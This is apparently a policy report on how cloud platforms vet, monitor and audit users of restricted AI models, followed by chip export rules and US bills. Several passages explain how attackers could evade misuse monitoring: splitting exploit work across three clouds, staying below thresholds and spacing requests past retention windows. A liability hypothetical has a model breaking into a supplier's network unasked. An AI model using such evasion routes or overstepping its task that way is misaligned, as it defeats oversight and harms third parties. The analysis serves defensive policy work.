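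Smaller cloud providers would probably find it harder to check users. Banks' spending on compliance with anti-money-laundering rules gives a comparison. The 11 banks that GAO studied each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on compliance in 2018, and small banks generally spent more in proportion to their size. The largest banks spent 0.5% to 0.7% of operating expenses, while one community bank spent 2.4%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020).

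Between 2014 and 2016, 40 of 86 banks that answered a survey by the US Government Accountability Office closed at least one money-transfer company's account for reasons related to money laundering. Often the customer had not supplied enough information. Some closures were probably justified, but a bank may also find it cheaper to drop an unusual customer than to investigate one. A cloud platform would face the same choice with a small security consultancy that brought in little revenue and regularly asked a model for exploits.

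## Monitoring use, keeping records and auditing the cloud company

A security consultancy that passes every identity check can still have its API key stolen, or start attacking the networks it promised to defend. A platform can notice either only if it has records of what customers do after it admits them.

### Three kinds of record

Account records contain the customer's name, contact details, means of payment and sign-ins. Usage volumes show how much the customer used each model and when, usually in tokens. Content means the prompts and answers. Usage volumes might show that use of a hospital's API key rose at three in the morning, but only the content would show whether someone was writing discharge letters or software exploits.

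Companies promise less privacy for account and usage data than for content. A customer can have OpenAI store its content in Europe, but OpenAI does not promise the same for billing information or usage statistics. Some customers arrange "zero data retention", under which the company keeps no prompts or answers. Google Cloud still records token counts and response times for OpenAI's models under this arrangement, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

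Who holds the content depends on the product, and so does how much of it they keep.

| Product | Account and usage records | Content | How much content, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Everything, up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud, run by Google | Google | Google | Everything, up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, which shares some with Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything, at least 30 days |
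| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Flagged requests, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's main models on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Everything, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Samples of flagged requests, period not stated |

On Foundry, Microsoft gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume, so Anthropic can end up with all three kinds of record. Google offers one version of Claude that Google runs and another that Anthropic manages. Anthropic processes the content in the version it manages, according to its *API and data retention*.

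### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for its Fable and Mythos models applies on every platform, even where the cloud company holds the data. On Foundry, customers who normally have zero data retention must create a separate Azure subscription to use these models.

Anthropic can also keep conversations for longer than thirty days for safety investigations and legal duties. Where it processes the content, it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

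Anthropic and Google describe data handling on Google Cloud differently. Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that customers must agree to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, and that both Google and the model's developer run automated investigations. In August, Google Cloud had named only itself as the investigator. Anthropic's and Google's accounts could both be true if Anthropic's software scans the data inside Google's cloud, but a hospital choosing between platforms would want written confirmation of that.

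Some customers objected to the rule. Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of it (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*). InfoQ (2026) reports that flagged content on Foundry can leave Microsoft's cloud for review by Anthropic, even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. InfoQ also quotes a Reddit user who said that a large Dutch bank had banned Claude on Foundry over its handling of data, but this is weak evidence about banks in general. The temporary exemption for some organisations on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026.

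### Terms on the three platforms

On Bedrock, a customer sets its retention level separately for each region, and can allow human review for one project while forbidding it elsewhere. An administrator can stop anyone in the organisation from turning review on. Even when a customer allows review, AWS reads content only for models whose developers require it. If AWS sends a request to another region for processing, it stores the content there.

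Google has three sets of terms. Under the terms for its ordinary models, Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days. Customers that signed a Cloud Master Agreement instead of accepting Google's standard online terms are exempt from this logging by default.

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* sets stricter terms for models that Google calls "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable, Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol. Google logs every prompt and answer and stores them outside the customer's account. Its staff may read them when necessary, regardless of what the customer had arranged before. Resellers must impose equivalent terms on their own customers.

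Google is more lenient with its own restricted model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but the logs stay in the customer's environment, and Google's staff may not read them if the customer has a master agreement. The same customer's prompts to Claude Fable would be open to human review. This difference is hard to justify by how dangerous the models are, although Google did at first limit Argon to vetted experts.

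For the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft reviews a sample of flagged prompts and answers and does not share them with the developer. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to switch off storage and human review. Microsoft says approved customers can confirm that storage is off by checking a setting called "ContentLogging".

An attacker can exploit these differences. If a request to an OpenAI model on Bedrock raises no flag, AWS keeps no copy to compare with what the same customer asks a week later. On Google Cloud, the request would normally still be in the log.

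### A suspected misuse case

Suppose a thief copies the hospital's API key and uses Claude Fable through Bedrock to look for a way into a water company's network. The classifiers that check each request may stop the most blatant ones, but the thief can present the rest as routine maintenance. AWS has a better chance of catching the thief by scanning the month's stored traffic, which would show that requests made with the key had shifted from operating schedules to pumps.

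Microsoft describes this kind of detection in more detail for the models it sells directly. Its system scores customers on how often their requests break the rules, how serious the violations are, and whether they look deliberate, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. Another AI model then usually reviews a sample of the flagged content. Microsoft says an employee may also review the content if that model is not confident enough, but needs a manager's approval to open it. For customers who run the model in the European Economic Area, these employees are based there too.

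AWS emails Bedrock customers to ask for an explanation of suspected misuse. If a hospital's key has been stolen and the email reaches the right person, that person can cancel the key and the hospital can keep using Bedrock. If nobody replies, AWS may suspend the whole hospital's access, and the thief can move on to another victim's key. If the customer itself is the attacker, emailing is a mistake because it gives the attacker time to destroy evidence. Microsoft usually lets a customer explain or fix the problem, except when the abuse is severe or recurring.

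It is uncertain whether anyone else would hear about the case. AWS does not give retained content to developers, though it could presumably send Anthropic a summary. AWS's published procedure mentions reports to the authorities only for child sexual abuse material. In June, Anthropic promised the government that it would report malicious activity, but AWS holds the evidence of such activity on Bedrock. Unless a private contract covers this, Anthropic may not know that there is anything to report.

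To appeal, the hospital would write to its AWS account team or to AWS Support. It could show that it had cancelled the key and that its own staff were asleep at the time. AWS would be reviewing its own decision, and it has published no deadline for answering. The hospital could not appeal to an outside body.

### Work spread over several platforms

A more careful attacker would split the work across cloud providers. They might ask Claude on Bedrock to explain how the water company's remote log-in software works, have a GPT model on Google Cloud review part of that software for bugs, and use another account on Foundry to write a working program that exploits one of them. A student or a security tester might make any of these requests, so only someone who can see all three could recognize the danger.

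Developers already know about this problem within their own services. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks across sessions and accounts, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes attackers who coordinate across accounts. The developers' solution is to store and compare traffic, but this cannot catch someone whose accounts are with different companies.

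Splitting the work across platforms also defeats simple thresholds. If each platform investigated a customer after 20 suspicious requests in 30 days, someone could send 15 to each of three platforms, 45 in total, without triggering an investigation. Spacing the requests out over several months would also avoid one, since most of the earlier records would have been deleted.

Platforms could send each other warnings, but they would first have to agree on how to recognise the same user. Private set intersection, the name-matching technique that Egan and Heim proposed for chip customers, fails if an attacker uses a key stolen from a hospital on one platform and a shell company on another. The companies could also compare payment details and internet addresses, which would catch more attackers but disclose more about other users.

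A warning also needs a standard meaning. It could contain an identifier, the type of activity, its severity, the strength of the evidence and an expiry date, without any prompts. Anthropic began a draft scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which suggests that rivals can at least discuss common definitions. Companies would need legal assurance that sharing warnings did not break antitrust or privacy law, and they would need to be required to withdraw any warning that proved wrong.

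Platforms need to withdraw mistaken warnings because a shared warning can cost an honest customer access to every platform. Suppose that 100,000 honest customers each use three platforms, and that each platform wrongly flags one customer in 1,000 each year. If the platforms act separately and their mistakes are unrelated, almost nobody loses access to all three. If every platform cuts off anyone whom another has flagged, about 300 honest customers do. A platform that receives a warning should therefore check its own records before deciding whether to suspend the customer, and suspend automatically only in emergencies.

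### Scanning content that staff cannot read

Customers' objections to retention have led both OpenAI and Anthropic to design systems that scan prompts without letting their own staff read them. OpenAI announced its system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. Software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert.

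Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. It sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

Both systems keep prompts private from the company's employees, but software on the company's machines still reads them. This arrangement suits the case of the stolen key because the hospital has good reason to investigate, knows which engineers were working that night, and may be the only party with a legal right to open the patient records in the prompts.

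This arrangement works poorly when the customer is dishonest, because the warning goes to the person under suspicion. OpenAI can still use the category and severity to decide whether to cut the customer off, and the customer can share its content to contest the decision. But a fake security consultancy could refuse to share its content, leaving OpenAI with an alert that none of its staff could check. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the content.

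If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero retention from such customers for particular models and let its staff read whatever its classifiers flag. But it promises to tell the customer in writing first, which would prompt a guilty customer to leave. One compromise would be to keep a sealed copy of the customer's data that the platform could open only with an independent reviewer's approval. Innocent customers would lose some privacy, but the reviewer would tell them afterwards.

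### Testing the cloud company

The cloud company also needs auditing, because it might approve customers carelessly, ignore alerts about a profitable account or let employees browse customers' prompts.

The simplest way to audit the checks is to repeat them on a random sample of approved customers. If 1% of approvals were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no wrong ones only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But the sample would probably miss a rare, dangerous customer. If a platform had approved 5,000 customers and one was a front for a ransomware gang, the sample would have a 6% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore add cases from riskier groups, such as new companies with foreign owners. It should also sample rejected applicants to find out whether the platform turns away honest ones.

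The auditor should also take a random sample of requests that reached a restricted model and look for the approval behind each one. This can reveal accounts that gained access without approval, which would not appear in a list of approved customers.

An auditor can use test accounts to see how the platform behaves when its staff do not know they are being watched. The auditor could apply as a shell company with a vague purpose, much as researchers did in the experiment with banks, and see whether anyone asks questions. With an approved account, the auditor could send a planned series of suspicious requests over several weeks and measure how long the platform takes to detect them. Because the prompts are the auditor's own, this can test even a private scanning system without exposing customer data. The auditor would need legal permission to use false identities, and the platform's monitoring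 staff must not know which accounts are tests.

Tamper-evident logs make it hard to rewrite the past. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. The platform can calculate a fingerprint for every log entry from that entry and the one before it:

fingerprint(n) = hash(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

If someone later edits entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. The platform sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day, so it cannot recalculate the whole chain without the auditor noticing. The log can hold a fingerprint of a prompt instead of the prompt itself, so the platform can delete the prompt after 30 days without breaking the chain. Mixing a random number into the fingerprint prevents people from working out the prompt by guessing. But the chain cannot prove that the platform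 recorded everything. The auditor can test that by asking an employee to open a test account's prompts, then checking that the access appears in the log.

In a revocation drill, the auditor gives the platform an unannounced order to cut off a test account, then keeps sending requests until they all fail. The test should cover every region, technical entry point and key. If the main entry point blocks the account after two minutes but a key still works in another region after 45 minutes, revocation took at least 45 minutes. Such delays are plausible, since Google says its setting to stop logging content for OpenAI's models can take up to 24 hours to reach all its servers, though a revocation may reach them faster. In June 2026, users lost access to Fable 5 within about four hours and 40 minutes of the government's written order, which includes any time Anthropic spent deciding what to do.

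### Lessons from other industries

An audit achieves little if nobody has set a standard for it or can act on the result. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation RAND, examines seven American systems for making companies follow security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. According to the report, such a system needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, ways to verify compliance, and means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

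They also recommend matching the rules to each company's risk and resources, and consulting those who have to follow them. For checks on AI users, that could mean frequent drills at AWS and a simpler annual review at a small provider with no restricted models.

No agency is clearly in charge of user monitoring, and each company writes its own requirements. A platform that monitors users poorly faces no obvious penalty beyond displeasing a developer. Verification also falls short, though it may improve with the outside auditors promised under the White House accord of September 2026.

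Mitch and colleagues propose three systems for AI developers and compare them with self-regulation. Their work is about protecting models from theft, misuse and tampering, so applying the systems to cloud companies' checks on users extends it.

| System | Who runs it | How it verifies compliance | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Audits, inspections, government hacking tests, quarterly risk reports | High | High | High |
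| Approval to sell to the federal government | The General Services Administration, through an extension of FedRAMP | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws, incident reports | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and others | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws, incident reports | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common system | Low | Low | Low |

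The researchers rated hypothetical systems using their own judgement. They recommend choosing a system based on how dangerous frontier AI seems and how far market pressure can be trusted to make companies careful.

Federal purchasing looks like a practical place to start with cloud platforms, because Congress would not need to pass a law and the biggest platforms already want government customers. An agency could require drills and sampled approvals as a condition of selling restricted models to it, and could suspend a platform that failed. But the government could not use this route against a provider that did not want its business, and such a provider might attract exactly the customers that others had rejected. Mandatory standards would cover those providers too, but at a higher cost. Under any of these systems, the auditor will be more independent if someone other than the platform chooses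 it.

### Government access to the records

Investigators can ask for anything a platform stores. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets different conditions for three broad kinds of records. Investigators can get a customer's name, address, payment details and log-in times with a subpoena, which often does not need a judge's approval. For more detailed usage records, they need a court order based on specific facts. For content, they usually get a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. The act lets them get some content without one, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails.

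The act covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. That description seems to fit companies that host AI models, although Congress wrote it decades before such services existed.

Constitutional protection for prompts is less certain. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers could not expect privacy in records they had given to their bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a long record of a phone's location because the record revealed so much about its owner's life. Months of someone's questions to an AI model probably reveal more than their bank records or their phone's location history.

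These rules limit what investigators can demand. They would offer less protection if Congress required platforms to report suspicious users as banks do, because the government would then receive the information without requesting it.

Deleting content quickly is a more dependable safeguard, but investigators can interrupt it by telling a company, under the same act, to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order. They can renew the request for another 90 days. If the content is in the hospital's own storage, investigators will normally have to approach the hospital, which can object, but if AWS holds it, a court can forbid AWS to tell the hospital about the demand.

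Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because Google stores its logs for OpenAI's models in the United States by default, where the government could obtain them under the foreign intelligence powers it has used on Microsoft accounts.

A platform that scans every prompt for exploits could also scan for other things. A government trying to find the source of a leak might ask it to flag anyone who pasted in part of a secret document, including journalists. Adding a classifier would take little work, and customers would probably not notice. A law could list the dangers that platforms may scan for on the government's behalf, ban other uses of the logs and require yearly figures on government demands. The auditor who tests the platform's drills could also check that the classifiers it runs are limited to the dangers on that list.

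## October to December 2026: new duties for data centres and competing bills in Congress

By December 2026, no federal law clearly required cloud platforms to check the people who send prompts to a model, but the Commerce Department had created a duty to check companies that rent chips abroad. The department's new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the name the Trump administration has told agencies to use.

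The rule deals with a gap in the controls on selling chips to China. Since October 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the text did not mention renting them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as data centres there served Chinese customers over the internet.

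### What the November rule restricts

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. There are 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

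The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. A German company that employs a Chinese engineer does not, so a data centre can apply the rule without checking anyone's passport.

The restriction still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Tokyo buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence for the change. This applies even if someone else imported the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which adds that American companies' data centres abroad get no exception. AWS must therefore follow the rule at its data centres in Tokyo.

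BIS exempted computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. A Chinese online shop can rent any number of chips abroad to decide which shoes to show a customer. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so the shop would lose it if it also used the chips to write product descriptions.

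### The threshold in chips

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the same score that the Diffusion Rule used. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

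12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it gives these companies access to 758 H100s. The number is lower for newer chips, according to National Law Review's calculations.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
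| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a low limit for a rule about advanced AI. If each H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 758 of them would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which earlier American rules treated a model as unusually powerful. A customer could still use them to adapt a published model or run one for many people, and BIS wanted to restrict running models as well as training them. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

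BIS counts the computing that the restricted companies receive, regardless of the data centre's total size. It appears to add the companies' computing together, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed the limit even though none would alone. It also combines the computing at "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share work as a single system.

This stops an operator from dividing a large Chinese customer among its own buildings, but is less effective when the customer splits its rentals between operators. A Chinese company could rent 400 H100s from each of two unrelated operators, and each would count only 6.3 million TPP. Training one model on all 800 chips would require connecting the two sites, which might make them "linked", but neither operator would necessarily know about the other. Running separate copies of a finished model would not require a connection.

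### Checking the customer's customers

If a data centre company in Japan orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker in Texas, the server maker has to find out who will use them. BIS expects the server maker to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The server maker must also be able to give this information to BIS.

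The data centre's largest customer is a software company in Singapore that will rent 800 of the chips. The server maker needs a licence if the software company's ultimate parent is in Shanghai. It may also need one if the software company is independent but trains models for a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's introduction to the rule extends the phrase "for an entity" to customers who train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

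If a data centre refuses to name its customers or has not checked them, BIS treats that as a warning sign. It then presumes that the server maker knew about a prohibited use, unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers used to have some reason not to ask awkward questions, because the export rules depended on what they knew. Now a data centre that does not answer such questions may be unable to buy chips.

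If no licence is needed, the server maker still has to warn the data centre that a later change of customers could require one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

This is a much stronger check than the Bedrock form. But the server maker sees only what the data centre gives it. It cannot watch the chips after delivery, and a data centre that wants to hide a Chinese customer can provide a false list or name a shell company instead of the true owner. The server maker also wants to make the sale. The data centre is much better placed to detect a problem because it knows who pays and how many chips each customer uses.

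Intermediaries are a concern because a supplier that checks only its direct customer can miss who ultimately receives the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

### The February deadline and earlier sales

Data centres that were already serving these companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. Data centres that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year but less so to one that already has all it wants.

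WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition this licence would lift, so a data centre's lawyers may struggle to explain what would be illegal on 18 February if its chips and customers had not changed. Companies can suggest changes until 19 January, but BIS does not have to make any before the deadline.

BIS also said that some earlier arrangements had already been illegal. It now reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to cover a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company, with more than half of its computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

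The older control and the new one can therefore apply to different data centres:

- A data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company. This is only 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but it is 60% of the total, so the older control applies.
- A data centre with 5,000 H100s rents 1,000 to a Chinese company. This is only 20% of the total, but it is 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

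The first data centre may have reasonably believed it was following the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable", and the claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's advice since 2009 that providing computing capacity is not an export.

### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of its existing ones. The argument is reasonable, since the chips are already controlled and remain subject to American rules after they leave the country. The export regulations also define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's use or user, so a transfer can happen without the item moving.

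The opposing argument is that the Tokyo data centre has kept its chips and sold a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. A court might decide that BIS can attach conditions to chips it has not yet licensed but cannot regulate the rental of chips sold years earlier.

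The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that government agencies were also divided over whether to issue the rule.

Even if the rule survives in court, its effect on China will depend on enforcement. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Moonshot could still get a licence, use Chinese chips or split its rentals among several providers to stay below the threshold.

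### Licences by country

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS sees an unacceptably high risk that someone there will pass the chips on to China. It exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

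Holland & Knight describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved organisations. This continues the approach of the 2025 Gulf deals. BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and abolished the "validated end user" status for data centres, along with its public standards.

### Why most model access is outside the rule

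The BIS rule regulates chips, and someone who uses a hosted model does not rent any. It does not cover a hacker in Moscow who sends a few hundred prompts through a stolen account, because the hacker has no measurable share of a data centre and is not a company with a headquarters. The rule does not require anyone to find out who wrote a prompt or what it was for. The German engineer at the American hospital can keep using Claude, and patients can keep using the hospital's chatbot.

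The rule also does not apply to computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, as National Law Review explains. A Chinese company can rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the control, although renting 758 in Osaka would trigger it. The 2024 proposal had almost the opposite gap, since it covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries. Together, the two would have covered most of the market.

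The rule could affect access to finished models in one way. BIS included customers that provide models to a restricted company, so if a Japanese firm rented 800 H100s in Osaka to run a chatbot for a Chinese bank, its data centre might need a licence. It would be much less clear how to count the chips if the firm used 8,000 and the bank accounted for a tenth of the traffic. The bank's share would be equivalent to 800 chips, just over the limit, but the bank would have no chips of its own and its share would change every hour.

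BIS could also use the rule to act against individual companies by sending them is-informed letters, like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. The power in this rule covers data centres and hardware, so it would not by itself let BIS decide who may send prompts.

BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's special control on the weights of advanced closed models and did not replace it. This makes it somewhat harder to argue that export law clearly covers a model such as Claude, although officials did not rely on that control for the June order.

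### The White House accord and its deadlines

Developers made a separate set of voluntary promises to the government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

On 3 December, the White House's AI task force set deadlines for carrying them out. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably use.

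Of the three largest cloud companies, only Google signed. The heads of Amazon and Microsoft attended the ceremony but did not sign. Neither company was among the six that the White House named in December, so neither appears to have joined since.

Their absence limits what the auditors can find out about users. An auditor at Anthropic could examine how the company chooses the organisations that get Mythos. But if an approved organisation uses the model through Bedrock, AWS holds the prompts, the sign-in records and the results of any misuse investigation. AWS has not promised under the accord to show these to Anthropic's auditor. Anthropic could ask for that right in its contract with AWS, but AWS would have to agree, and perhaps the customers would too.

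Google differs because it develops Gemini and also resells Claude and OpenAI's models. Its audit may cover the reselling business or only Gemini. If it covers only Gemini, no auditor would examine the checks that the three major clouds run on other developers' customers.

### Three proposals in Congress

In early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the government would do before anything goes wrong.

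| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Main way of controlling models | Evaluation, with power to block | Approval before release | Government evaluators inside AI companies, with power to block |
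| Other features | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four others, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which critics attacked for overriding state laws. Policy Gradients, published by the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the July version as a compromise. That version would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would override new state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

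Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the other two proposals do not override them either. A state could therefore try to require cloud companies to verify the users of dangerous models. But a platform facing different identity rules in several states would probably ask Congress for a single standard.

### Models, releases and users

The three proposals would give the government power over models and their release, rather than over who may use them. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act would also end an ambiguity, because the White House maintains that it never grants permission, whereas officials with a legal power to refuse approval would have to use it openly.

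Approving a model's release does not determine who can use it. A regulator could approve a model on condition that the developer sells it only to vetted organisations. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was an informal version of this. If Congress wants the regulator to have that power, it would do better to put the power and the vetting criteria in law than to leave officials to negotiate restrictions for each model.

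The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could find out how a developer approves its users and whether it follows its own policy. The evaluators would have the same difficulty as the accord's auditors in checking a model on Bedrock, because AWS holds much of the evidence.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If the hospital used Claude on Bedrock to repair its scheduling program, and the model broke into a supplier's network without being told to in order to get a missing file, the supplier could seek compensation from Anthropic, even though Anthropic could not have watched the model do it. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to demand better monitoring from AWS, even if Congress did not require it. The liability would give much less reason to check identities, because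 it applies to unintended actions, and a thief who uses the hospital's key to attack a water company intends the harm.

These proposals place their main duties on developers. A cloud company that trains its own frontier model, as Google does, would have the same duties for that model. The law would affect it less directly as a reseller, mainly when the government blocked a model its customers were already using. A clearer power to block models would not protect those customers from another shutdown like the one in June. Congress could require that customers get notice, or time to finish essential work.

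### Appeals

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can usually ask a US federal court to overturn an agency's final decision if it was arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a developer could use the Act to challenge the new regulator's decision to block its model.

This would improve on the June order. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of court review, which left Legion LegalTech with the harder argument that officials had exceeded their legal authority. Lawsuits are still slow compared with the pace of AI, and few courts would have decided a case before GPT-5.6's limited preview ended. A developer would also need a quick appeal to someone other than the official who refused, with a deadline for the answer.

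Users would gain little from either procedure. If AWS turned away a small security consultancy because it looked risky, the consultancy could not sue under the 1946 act, which applies only to government agencies. It could appeal to someone outside AWS only if Congress created that right.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of the three proposals is law. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The same deadline applies to the Remote Access Security Act.

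The new Congress may be more interested. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

Even with a majority, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass such a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors in July, while the SAFE AI draft has one, Maloy. The need for Republican support may favour the least demanding of the three bills, unless another episode like the June shutdown changes what Republicans will accept. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until about September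 2028, because the draft delays them by 18 months.

### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China's draft export controls make a similar distinction between technology and its use over the internet. The commerce ministry proposed them on 16 October for 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. They would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers.

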